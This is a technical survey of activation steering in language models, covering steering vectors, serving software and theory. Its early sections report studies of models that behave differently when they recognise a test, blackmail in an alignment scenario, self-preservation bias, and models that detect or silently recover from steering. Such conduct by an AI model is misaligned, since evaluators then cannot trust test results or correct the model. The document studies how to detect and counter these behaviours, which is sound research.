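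Outside evaluators usually can't steer a commercial model because they lack access to its activations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and could not rule out that Opus 4.6's low rates of deception came partly from evaluation awareness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured awareness without steering in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). It counted remarks about testing in the models' reasoning and answers, and separately asked models to distinguish evaluations from real deployment tasks.

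Another AISI team repeated Anthropic's steering method on GLM-5, an open model, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. The details below come from an AI-generated news summary, Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, so they need some caution. The team reused Anthropic's contrast pairs and added control pairs on unrelated subjects, such as placing a book on the top shelf versus the bottom shelf.

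The book vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation versus deployment. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to frequent remarks about being tested and no blackmail. The effects didn't always grow steadily with the coefficient. The team still thought Anthropic's experiments probably revealed a real effect of evaluation awareness, but wanted more evidence.

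If the summary is accurate, subtracting an unrelated vector, such as one about bookshelves, can also change a model's behaviour. This is a serious problem for the contrast-pair vectors, because a change after subtracting a testing vector then doesn't establish that the loss of test awareness caused it. Evaluators would need to compare the testing vector with vectors from many unrelated contrast pairs, and count only an effect that clearly exceeds theirs.

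### Evidence from open models

Steering can fairly easily suppress a model's remarks about being tested. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) used probes trained on short passages of reasoning to find directions for test awareness in three open models. It then steered the models on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows how often the models displayed evaluation awareness.

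| Model | Steered away from awareness | Unsteered | Steered towards awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 0.0% | 22.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3 | 0.0% | 13.0% | 64.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | 0.0% | 7.1% | 19.1% |

A model that mentions being tested less often after steering may still behave differently than it would in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that how well a model distinguished tests internally did not necessarily predict how often it mentioned them. To check whether steering produces the model's real-use behaviour, researchers need a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know.

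*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, a 2026 conference paper, trained a model to behave differently in evaluations. It continued the model's pretraining on documents stating that the model writes type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, during evaluation but not in deployment. A steering vector then suppressed the model's evaluation awareness and made it act as if deployed. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua described working on similar test models when Anthropic published its Sonnet 4.5 results, so two groups had separately reached much the same use of steering.

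Steering had less success in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). The model in this paper had learned to output a marker whose frequency depended on whether the prompt looked like an evaluation. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency to nearly zero on every dataset, and none of the steering vectors worked as well. The comparison covers only one specially trained model, and a model that distrusts such statements might respond differently.

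Other studies have struggled to attribute changes in behaviour to evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) copied 16 contrast pairs from an earlier paper and used their mean difference to steer away from evaluation. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks, refusals fell from 31.0 to 23.1 per cent, but mentions of testing fell only from 14.0 to 11.0 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. Intervening on 10,000 selected neurons instead gave a similar refusal rate, 22.3 per cent, and cut mentions of testing to 1.5 per cent. The vector may therefore have weakened refusal partly through something other than reduced evaluation awareness, since steering vectors for unrelated behaviours are also known to weaken refusal.

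*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered two open models to see whether they had been hiding a preference for their own survival during tests. Suppressing evaluation awareness did not increase the measured bias in either model. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, steering away from awareness lowered the bias from 33.2 per cent to 22.4 per cent, and steering towards it lowered the bias to 27.0 per cent. Since opposite interventions both lowered the bias, the change probably doesn't depend on what the vector represents.

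*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* used 270 contrast pairs to steer a model's representation of whether an automated system or a person would grade it. Steering towards the automated grader made the model behave worse. Both kinds of grading are tests, so evaluators who remove only a model's general sense of being tested may miss a difference that affects its behaviour.

### Models that notice or correct for steering

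All these experiments assume that the model doesn't detect the intervention or work around it. In the tests by McKenzie and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B went off topic and then restarted in 7.4 per cent of its steered answers, and about half of these restarts improved the answer. The four smaller models recovered less than 1 per cent of the time. None of the models restarted in any of the 7,892 answers without steering.

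The model may simply be reacting to what it has written. An unsteered Llama given the beginning of an off-topic answer corrected itself 7 to 13.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model. The unsteered model's corrections succeeded about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the steered model's.

Having earlier on-topic text to follow seems to explain only part of why the model stays on topic after a correction. Continuations written under steering averaged 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text, 30.4 after a passage of ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The correction may just provide better context than the ordinary passage, so the result doesn't establish that the model monitors its own activations.

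Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, tested detection more directly. They added a concept's vector at one token and asked the model whether anyone had altered its activations and, if so, with what concept. They then fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The table gives results for four of the seven.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Correct concept after training |
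|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

After training, none of the models reported a vector when one was absent. But they had learned to recognise a particular kind of vector rather than interference in general. Gemma detected vectors built by other methods if they pointed in roughly the same direction as its training vectors, and almost never detected the rest.

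Detecting steering didn't help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. Part of the difference arose because the originals produced nonsense at high steering strengths, while the trained models stayed fluent. The training also cut Gemma's score on the GSM8K mathematics questions from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent.

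Because steering is rare in ordinary use, a model that notices it could still infer that it is being tested, which is what the evaluator is trying to hide.

"Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering" searched for steering settings that change a model's output without the model noticing. It started each answer with a statement that the model had detected an injected thought, then let the model name the concept. Gemma 3 27B named it correctly in 31.6 per cent of trials on average. Qwen3-32B did so once in 14,040 trials, but the vectors also had little effect on its other answers. For "garlic", nearly every setting that steered Gemma effectively also led it to name the concept over 90 per cent of the time, but with one setting for "silk", the steering had a clear effect and Gemma never named the concept. Naming the concept is an uncertain measure of detection, because a model steered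 towards garlic is likely to write "garlic" whether or not it has noticed the steering.

### Whether steering will keep working

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026) argues that evaluators should plan now for steering to fail. A model can recover from a weak vector, and a strong one makes it incoherent. If the range of usable strengths between them narrows as models improve, eventually no strength will work.

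The post supports this with a small test on Gemma 3 models of different sizes. The test used the difference between "owl" and "hawk" to try to make each model call a caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The smaller models gave this wrong answer at some steering strengths, but the largest became incoherent before it did. On two more questions, tried only on the three smallest models, the usable range of strengths was also narrower for the larger models.

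This is weak evidence for a general limit. Each vector came from a single pair, and the test measured damage with only five programming questions. Commenters objected that better methods might still work as models get larger, and one recommended steering more layers. The post's author also suspected that well-known facts are unusually hard to override because large models store them redundantly. The author thought a model's sense of being tested may be easier to change because it is a vaguer inference.

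The recovery effect observed so far looks too small to overturn results such as Anthropic's. Llama's restarts are rare and visible in the text, so evaluators can count them, and the Sonnet 4.5 vectors clearly reduced mentions of testing. However, McKenzie and colleagues measured only explicit restarts, and recovery without one could be more common. They used harmless distractions and list steering of evaluation awareness as an open question. The recovery rate also depends on the prompt, since telling Llama to get back on track if it went off-topic raised successful recoveries from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent.

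Resistance to steering would matter most when steering appears to change nothing. If a model silently recovers its awareness of the test, it will keep behaving well, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that awareness made no difference. The result on Anthropic's financial crimes scenarios, which stayed at zero under steering, is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, unless evaluators can also show that the vector stopped the model from recognizing the test and not just from mentioning it.

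## Software and serving

Evaluators who have access to a model's activations still need software that can change them while the model runs. At first, each research group wrote its own code for each paper. Researchers now do much of this work with packages that anyone can install, some of which are based directly on a paper's code. For example, Vogel (2024) acknowledges taking some of the code in *repeng* from Zou and colleagues' representation engineering repository.

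### Hooks

Most of these tools rely on hooks. A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to part of a model, such as a layer. It runs whenever that part finishes its computation, and it can either store the result or change it. In outline, the code for extracting and adding a vector looks like this:

```
function read(activations):
    store activations[last token]
    return activations

function steer(activations):
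    return activations + alpha * v

attach read to layer 13
positive = stored activations after running the positive examples
negative = stored activations after running the negative examples
v = mean(positive) - mean(negative)

remove read, attach steer to layer 13
generate an answer to the user's prompt
remove steer
```

As written, the second hook changes the activations at every token, including those in the prompt. To reproduce contrastive activation addition, the researcher would have to limit the hook to tokens after the prompt.

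The hook must also suit the software that runs the model. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for open models, arranges activations in a three-dimensional table, while vLLM, an engine for serving models to many users, puts the tokens of all current requests into one two-dimensional table. According to *VERS*, vLLM also keeps two parts of the residual stream separate, so a hook has to work on their sum. The sample code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) takes only the first part of a layer's output, so it seems to record an incomplete residual stream. A vector computed that way could differ from one computed in Transformers, even with the same model and examples.

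### Tools for research

TransformerLens, nnsight and pyvene are general libraries that give researchers access to a model's internal values but mostly leave them to write the steering method themselves. Wu and colleagues, for instance, used pyvene for AxBench. TransformerLens dates from 2022, but it and nnsight were still in use when *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) tested both against newer systems.

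Other packages include steering methods. repeng makes control vectors in the style of representation engineering, and can make one in under a minute, according to its page on a Python package site, *representation engineering / control vectors*. A listing on GitHub gave repeng's last update as September 2025, so maintenance may have slowed. The same listing includes steering-vectors, another package for Hugging Face models.

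*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's AISteer360 toolkit, which divides every activation steering method into four parts. An estimator computes the vector, a selector chooses where to apply it, a transform changes the activations, and a gate decides at each step whether to act. The toolkit uses these parts to build activation addition, contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention. The first two share a transform but differ in their estimators. A researcher can therefore replace one part and see what difference it makes. The toolkit also covers prompting, fine-tuning and changes to how the model picks tokens, and it can test all of these methods, including activation steering, on the same task.

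AISteer360 runs on Transformers. Miehling and colleagues say Transformers is much slower than vLLM, which makes it hard to run large benchmarks such as MMLU on steered models. Slow software may be one reason so few steering papers report effects on general capabilities.

*EasySteer*, from Zhejiang University, runs on vLLM instead. It supports contrastive activation addition, LoReFT and sparse autoencoder features, and includes ready-made vectors for eight areas, including safety, personality and writing style. Its developers added a faster mode in 2026. One demonstration shows a side effect of steering with a happiness vector, in which a model asked to comfort someone whose dog had died called the loss "a very special and joyful occasion".

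People who run models on their own computers often use llama.cpp, which has built-in support for control vectors. Debian's manual page lists options for loading several vectors, setting the strength of each and choosing a range of layers. Its tool for making vectors, *cvector-generator*, was first released in June 2024 and gained a mean-based method ten days later, in addition to principal component analysis. According to NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b8416*, a later release added control vector support for models that lacked it, including Qwen3.5.

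Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin started in 2023, lets visitors steer models without installing anything. Other programs can fetch sparse autoencoder features from it, as EasySteer does.

### Why serving is harder

Steering requires little arithmetic. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* counts 2n operations for scaling and adding a vector of n numbers, compared with 24n² for each token in an ordinary layer, excluding attention to earlier tokens. In Llama 2 7B, where n is 4,096, that is about 8,000 operations against 400 million. The slowdown comes mostly from the way fast engines organise computation.

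A forward pass consists of many short operations on a graphics processor (GPU). According to *Foundry* (2026), launching them one by one from the CPU can take up a significant share of the total time. Engines therefore record the whole sequence as a CUDA graph and launch it all at once. An ordinary hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, so it can't run in the middle of a recorded sequence, and its users have to turn CUDA graphs off.

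Engines also process many requests together. In continuous batching, which *vTensor* (2024) describes, a new request immediately replaces a finished one, so the mix of requests keeps changing. One user may want an honesty vector at strength 2, another a humour vector at strength −1, and a third no steering. The software must track which tokens belong to which request and apply the right vector, if any, to each.

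Steering can also interfere with caching. Many requests start with the same text, such as a company's system prompt, and engines save time by reusing the keys and values already computed for it. If one request adds a vector to every token of that prompt at layer 10, the keys and values in later layers reflect the vector, and an unsteered request that reused them would be partly steered. To avoid this, the engine can keep a separate cache for each vector and strength, which uses more memory, or steer only the tokens after the shared text.

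Even with the second solution, keys and values from steered answers stay in the store as a conversation continues. If the operator sets the coefficient to zero halfway through, later answers will still use them unless the engine recomputes them without steering.

### Measured slowdowns

Blum and colleagues measured this overhead on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how much longer users waited between tokens than with unsteered vLLM. The TransformerLens and nnsight figures are for steering one layer.

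| System | Where the steering code runs | Extra time between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Outside CUDA graphs | 443% |
| nnsight | Outside CUDA graphs | 154% |
| EasySteer, general mode | Outside CUDA graphs | 148% to 510%, over four methods |
| EasySteer, split mode | Between sections of the graph | Up to 68% |
| OrigaMI | Inside the graph | 1.2% for one layer, at most 8% for the same four methods |

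EasySteer also has a mode that runs inside the graph and adds about as little overhead as OrigaMI, but it handles only simple vectors. OrigaMI is the team's own system, so an independent test would be useful, although the large gap between code inside and outside the graph is consistent with the explanation above.

The results for EasySteer's general mode look very different from those its developers published. *EasySteer* reports that steering every layer of a model with 1.5 billion parameters reduced throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, by only 6.5 to 12.3 per cent in batches. On long answers it was also 22 times as fast as repeng. The two tests used different models and hardware, but the baseline may matter more. In the developers' test, unsteered vLLM produced only about 68 tokens per second for a single request, which is slow for such a small model. CUDA graphs may therefore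 have been off for the baseline too, which would hide most of the slowdown from running without them.

OrigaMI avoids the slowdown by building the steering operation into the recorded graph. A small table in GPU memory marks which interventions apply to which request, and the engine updates it before each forward pass without changing the graph. Across nine interventions and four models, throughput fell by an average of 1.84 per cent. An operator can switch off an intervention in microseconds, whereas restarting the engine took 28 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. OrigaMI can't yet apply different interventions to requests that share stored text.

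Two plug-ins for vLLM let each request have its own steering settings. *vLLM-lens*, from a UK government repository, can apply different vectors to requests in the same batch. It also works with Inspect, a framework for testing models, so evaluators can steer a model during an ordinary evaluation. IBM's plug-in began after David Cox, one of the company's research leaders, asked, "Do your techniques work on vLLM?" *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that keeps CUDA graphs on by default and lets each request override the vector, layers and strength. The project's GitHub page, IBM's *vLLM.hook*, had only 154 stars in the summer of 2026.

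llama.cpp has been less flexible. On Good First Issue, a site that lists open requests to software projects, a user who steered creative writing with a set of sliders complained of having to restart the server after every change.

Operators can also avoid the problem by building the vector into the model's weights, without adding computation at inference, if every user should get the same one. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) instead changes the stored keys and values once, before the answer begins. This took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as no steering, while ordinary activation steering took about 15. However, operators can't simply reuse a residual-stream vector on the stored keys and values, because the intervention is different.

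There is little sign so far that companies serve steered models to the public. The deployed systems that Blum and colleagues cite are monitors, such as Google's probes for detecting misuse of Gemini and a detector of personal information at the Japanese company Rakuten. Monitors need many of the same hooks as steering, but they only read the activations.

### Are the results comparable?

Shared code makes comparisons fairer when one team runs all the methods through it, as Wu and colleagues did for AxBench. It helps less with comparisons between papers, because users of the packages choose the important settings themselves.

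AISteer360's sycophancy example uses contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B, as Panickssery and colleagues did, but with different settings. It steers at layer 15 with a coefficient of −10, whereas their main results used layer 13 and coefficients of −1 and 1. Its code also sets the token range to "all", so it steers the prompt, which the original method does not. The coefficients can't be compared directly because AISteer360 makes scaling the vector optional. In the example, the steered model stopped agreeing with the user and instead replied that it had no personal opinions, which is less sycophantic but avoids the question.

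Layer numbering isn't standard either. The sample code for repeng counts from the end of the model, so its layers −5 to −17 in Mistral-7B are layers 27 to 15 when counted from zero at the start. llama.cpp takes a first and last layer and includes both. OrigaMI writes "15:23" for layers 15 to 23, although the same notation in Python would stop at 22. A layer number also doesn't specify where in the layer to intervene, and OrigaMI offers eight places.

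The configuration file in Ko and colleagues' plug-in comes closest to a complete description. It specifies the model, steering method, coefficient, layers and location of the vector, and the team hopes developers will exchange such files. EasySteer's library and llama.cpp's vector files also let people reuse finished vectors. In llama.cpp, the user sets the strength and layer range when starting the program, so anyone who shares a vector needs to pass on those numbers too. The packages describe these settings differently, so people who move a vector between packages have to translate them correctly.

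### Moving vectors between models

Even with a standard file format, a vector would not work on every model. GPT-2-XL's activations have 1,600 numbers and Llama 2 7B's have 4,096, so a vector from one can't be added to the other's activations. Two models with activations of the same length may still use different directions for the same property, because each learned its own during training.

Steering vectors transfer most easily between closely related models. Panickssery and colleagues' vectors from the base version of Llama 2 also worked in the chat version, and Cao and colleagues' vectors also worked in models fine-tuned from Llama 2.

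*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) transfers vectors between models with activations of different lengths. The method uses each model's unembedding, the table of vectors that turns its final activations into token scores. If these tables have a similar shape in two models, a matrix A can translate directions from one into the other:

v_target = A v_source

Translating steering vectors between models worked within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families. In GPT-2, subtracting vectors translated from other models could reduce toxic text. The method depends on the models having similar unembeddings, so these results give little reason to expect it to work between unrelated models. It translates only the vector's direction, so the user still has to choose a layer and coefficient for the new model.

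*Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) found that, within a single model, an optimised vector transferred better between languages the more similarly the model represented them. For an unrelated model, computing a new vector from the same contrast pairs is usually safer than reusing the old one.

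## Why adding a vector works

With a good theory of steering, researchers could predict, before running the steered model, which behaviours a vector can change, at which layer, how large a coefficient it needs, and what side effects it will have. They still find most of this by trial. Directional agreement and d′ give a rough ranking of behaviours or layers, but users then have to test several layers and usually discover side effects only by measuring them. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes the choice of coefficient as largely heuristic.

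Existing theories are better at predicting how the output changes as the coefficient rises. Tests have supported several of these predictions, but the theories have parameters that must be fitted for each model and behaviour.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual explanation of steering is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent properties as directions in activation space. Bigelow and colleagues separate it into the claims that a linear probe can read a property from an activation, that moving the activation along a direction changes the property in the output, and that each activation is a sum of such directions.

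*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) cites observations of linear structure in both word vectors and language models. But the main evidence for linear structure in language models is that steering works, so using that structure to explain steering nearly restates the result.

Park, Choe and Veitch gave a more precise version in 2023 for the model's last step, which scores token y after text x by taking the dot product of a final activation λ(x) and the token's vector γ(y). They define a concept such as "male to female" as a set of ordered pairs, including ("king", "queen"). According to Bigelow and colleagues' summary of the argument, all the directions that make a concept more likely are parallel if the model has learned the right odds between the concept and its opposite. The mean difference should then point in that shared direction.

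The definition also requires the direction to be selective. In the notation of *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), adding a concept's direction d to an activation ℓ must leave the probability of any unrelated property z unchanged:

Pr(z | ℓ + αd) = Pr(z | ℓ)

By this standard, a vector for openness that also changes how often a model refuses harmful requests has not isolated openness.

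The formal version also raises a problem with comparing angles, because a model's outputs alone can't determine whether two directions are at right angles. Doubling the first number of every activation and halving the first number of every token vector leaves all the dot products unchanged, and therefore all the outputs. But the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Park, Choe and Veitch deal with this by choosing coordinates in which unrelated concepts are at right angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

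The main evidence against the hypothesis concerns properties that need more than one dimension (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). For instance, the days of the week would fit naturally on a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday would then point in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, and the seven steps would average to zero. Even if the model represented every day perfectly, adding the mean difference for "the next day" would change nothing, though rotating the activation would work.

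Some newer methods, such as FLAS, don't add a fixed vector. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that a single direction can't approximate well. This is plausible, but Braun steers only with contrastive activation addition. Stronger evidence would be a non-linear method that works on the behaviours where the vector fails.

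### Reading and changing a property

The probes in AxBench detected concepts well but steered badly. This can happen if an earlier layer writes the same information about a concept into two numbers in the activation and later layers use only the first. A probe can then detect the concept perfectly from the second number, but changing that number has no effect on the output.

Conversely, later layers may respond strongly to a direction along which activations hardly vary in ordinary text, so a probe has little to learn from.

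### The effect of a small push

For a small coefficient, calculus gives a simple account of what steering does. If o(h) is the list of token scores that the model computes from activation h, then:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Here J, the Jacobian, is the derivative of the scores with respect to the activation. It is a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which the score of that row's token changes as that column's number changes.

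Suppose that, on one prompt, the row of J for "yes" is (2, 0) and the row for "no" is (0, 1). Adding 0.1 times v = (1, 1) raises the score of "yes" by 0.2 and the score of "no" by 0.1, so the gap between them shifts by 0.1 in favor of "yes". On another prompt, the rows might be (0.5, 0) and (0, 1.5), and the same addition would shift the gap by 0.1 in favor of "no". Because J depends on the prompt, one vector can have opposite effects on two questions, as Tan and colleagues found.

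This account also explains why predictors of steerability based on activations alone are limited. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) compares Tan's slope measure of steerability with several measures of how well positive and negative activations separate at each layer. Separation depends only on the activations, but the slope also depends on J, so two behaviours with equally well-separated activations can differ in steerability.

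For a one-token answer, a single backward pass gives the derivative of the score gap with respect to the activations at every layer. The dot product of a layer's derivative with v predicts the initial slope of the score gap as v is added at that layer. The effect on long answers is harder to predict, because each steered token changes the context for the next.

### Why large coefficients fail

The error in this approximation grows roughly with the square of the coefficient α. Doubling α doubles the predicted change but multiplies the error by about four, so the approximation stops being useful as α grows.

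A large steering coefficient can make the activations from different prompts almost indistinguishable, partly because of normalisation. Most language models rescale the activation to a standard size before each attention or MLP step, and again before computing the token scores. Suppose two prompts give the activations (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the steering vector is (1, 0). Adding the vector with a coefficient of 10 gives (10, 1) and (10, −1). Rescaled to length 1, these become about (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1), which are much closer together than the original activations.

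Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a general version of this for steering at every token position. As the coefficient grows without limit, the scores depend only on the steering vector, not the prompt. At a coefficient of 200, the tokens that became most likely included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "terror" and "murderous" for evil. The output at that strength still reflects the steered concept, but the model no longer answers the question.

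The other reason is that a large push produces activations unlike any the model normally computes. The later layers learned to handle activations that come from text, and they may not behave sensibly on very different ones. Bigelow and colleagues therefore apply their theory only at strengths where the behaviour still rises steadily. In Llama-3.1-8B, this range was −3 to 3 for personas such as narcissism, but only −1.5 to 1.5 for two nihilistic personas.

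### A theory of the coefficient

To study intermediate strengths, Taimeskhanov and colleagues use a highly simplified model. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, each context contains tokens from only one concept, and the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly. Under these assumptions, steering with the mean difference multiplies each token's probability by a factor that grows or shrinks exponentially:

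p_α(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) exp(αM(z))

M(z) is the average log probability of token z after the positive examples minus its average after the negative ones. The table shows its effect on three tokens with invented starting probabilities.

| M(z) | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 26% | 84% | 98% |
| 1 | 9% | 32% | 14% | 2% |
| 0 | 90% | 43% | 3% | Under 0.1% |

The token with an M of 1 gains probability at first, then loses it to the token with an M of 2. The theory predicts this rise and fall for most tokens, with tokens outside the target concept peaking earlier. The total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve. The best coefficient is large enough to make the concept likely but small enough that a few words don't yet take most of the probability.

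The theory also predicts side effects. For small coefficients, cross-entropy rises by:

½ α² × (average variance of M)

For a perfectly trained model, the added error has no term proportional to α, because the error is already at its minimum and a small step in either direction raises it only slightly. Halving a small coefficient therefore roughly halves its effect on the scores but cuts the added error to about a quarter. Real models aren't perfectly trained, so adding a vector can also reduce the error. The wedding vector from 2023 slightly improved GPT-2-XL's predictions even on unrelated sentences.

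Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models with a few million to several billion parameters, using 12 concepts including joy, lying and mathematics. The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell as predicted. Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, was U-shaped around a steering coefficient of zero and levelled off at large coefficients. The concept's presence in generated text mostly followed an S-shaped curve, with exceptions where punctuation became the most likely output.

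The simplified model doesn't have multiple layers, so it can't predict which layer to steer. Its predictions of which tokens would dominate at high strengths held at the final layer but generally failed at intermediate layers, where people usually steer. To narrow the search for a good strength, the team suggests first finding the strength at which the output degenerates, then looking below it for the strongest effect that keeps cross-entropy within a chosen limit.

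### Steering as a shift in belief

Bigelow and colleagues derive a similar S-shaped curve from an equation for the model's belief in a persona. In this equation, steering shifts the starting log odds and examples add evidence. If the log odds are a linear function of the activation h, w·h + b, then adding αv shifts them by α(w·v), which is the same for every input.

The theory predicts how many examples it takes before the persona becomes more likely than not. Suppose the log odds start at −4 and N examples add √N. Without steering, the odds are even after 16 examples. If steering adds 2, they are even after 4. The team fitted the starting log odds, the effect of steering and the growth of evidence to each persona, and the predicted and measured numbers of examples had a correlation of 0.97. The theory also worked on a task with deliberately swapped sentiment labels, so it isn't limited to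 personas.

These predictions work well for averages, but a constant shift could never produce the reversals that Tan and colleagues found on individual questions. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their model fits averages better than raw answers.

In the experiments, steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, which the theory doesn't explain. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Those models may represent the belief non-linearly or not represent the concept at all, or the method may have found a poor vector.

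### Different vectors with the same effect

If an output is the sum of two numbers in the activation, adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) raises the output by 1, although the two vectors are at right angles. Adding (−1, 2) also raises it by 1, although this vector points partly away from (1, 0). It is therefore impossible to tell from the output alone which vector was added.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this into a general argument. In the example, J is (1, 1), and the difference between the first two vectors, (1, −1), has no effect because J(1, −1) = 0. All the vectors that J turns into zero form its null space. If v₀ is in the null space, then:

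J(v + v₀) = Jv

Adding any multiple of v₀ to v gives another vector with the same first-order effect, so infinitely many vectors have that effect. The argument assumes that the network is differentiable, that the prompts are varied enough for different levels of a trait to produce different activations, and that steering can affect the output. The researcher may read and change activations at one layer. The proof covers only the linear approximation.

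The proof also needs a null space, which those assumptions don't guarantee. The vocabulary has far more tokens than the activation has numbers, so every possible change to the activation could affect some token's score. The same null space must also work for every prompt. If J is (1, 1) on one prompt and (1, 0) on another, adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) has the same effect on the first prompt but different effects on the second. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that more prompts can't reveal a direction to which the model never responds, which is true but doesn't show how many such directions exist.

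They estimate that 86 to 94 per cent of the dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B have no effect on the output. But they measured how activations vary across 200 prompts, not how the output responds to changes in them. If they took one activation per prompt, the sample could span at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so most would show no variation even if they affected the output. They acknowledge that they haven't shown these dimensions match the null space of J.

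The experiments used mean-difference vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, each computed from 50 contrast pairs. The researchers added a random perpendicular vector to each one and used classifiers to score the steered text for the trait. This addition changed the scores by an average Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread) of 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. By convention, a d below 0.2 is negligible. In a further test on different kinds of prompts, however, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to noisy classifiers, but noise widens the spread and would normally make d smaller.

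They also compared the mean difference with a vector from principal component analysis. The two vectors had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet d between the texts steered with them stayed below 0.27. This result is hard to interpret because the reported values of d compare steered texts only with each other, and two vectors that both had very little effect would also produce similar scores.

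Adding a random vector changed the models' output, but not in a way that the trait classifiers detected. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a random vector as long as v, the token scores moved 54 to 84 per cent as far in Llama as they had when v was added, and 85 to 105 per cent as far in Qwen. They stress that replacing v with a random vector moved the scores even further, but this is unsurprising because replacing v both removes one vector and adds another.

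The experiments therefore support the claim that many vectors can produce the same level of a trait while changing the output in other ways, which is weaker than the claim in the title. Work on refusal cones and on hundreds of code-writing vectors at right angles to each other also supports this weaker claim. It is still enough for the paper's main conclusion, that successful steering doesn't by itself establish that a vector is the model's own representation of a property.

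Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest three ways to narrow the choice of direction: require the directions for different properties to be independent, prefer sparse vectors, or keep only directions whose effect stays the same across settings. They did not test these methods.

### Replacing a vector with text

A steering vector may also have the same effect as a piece of text. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis from August 2026, tested this with a vector that makes a model answer in German. The vector was the mean difference between the model's activations on German and English versions of the same questions and answers.

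The method first adds the vector at the tokens between the user's prompt and the answer, and records the activations at four layers. It then removes the vector and searches for a string of ordinary tokens to put after the prompt, changing one token at a time to bring the activations as close as possible to the recorded ones. The thesis reports that the suffix found this way reproduced the vector's effect on behaviour almost perfectly, and that suffixes transferred well to other prompts and models.

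This supports the view that prompts and vectors can act through the same internal states. It also suggests that the German vector, at the strength used, puts the model in a state that some input could also produce. But the suffix can be unreadable, so that state may still be far from those that occur in normal use. German is also a favourable case, because a plain request to answer in German would normally have the same effect.
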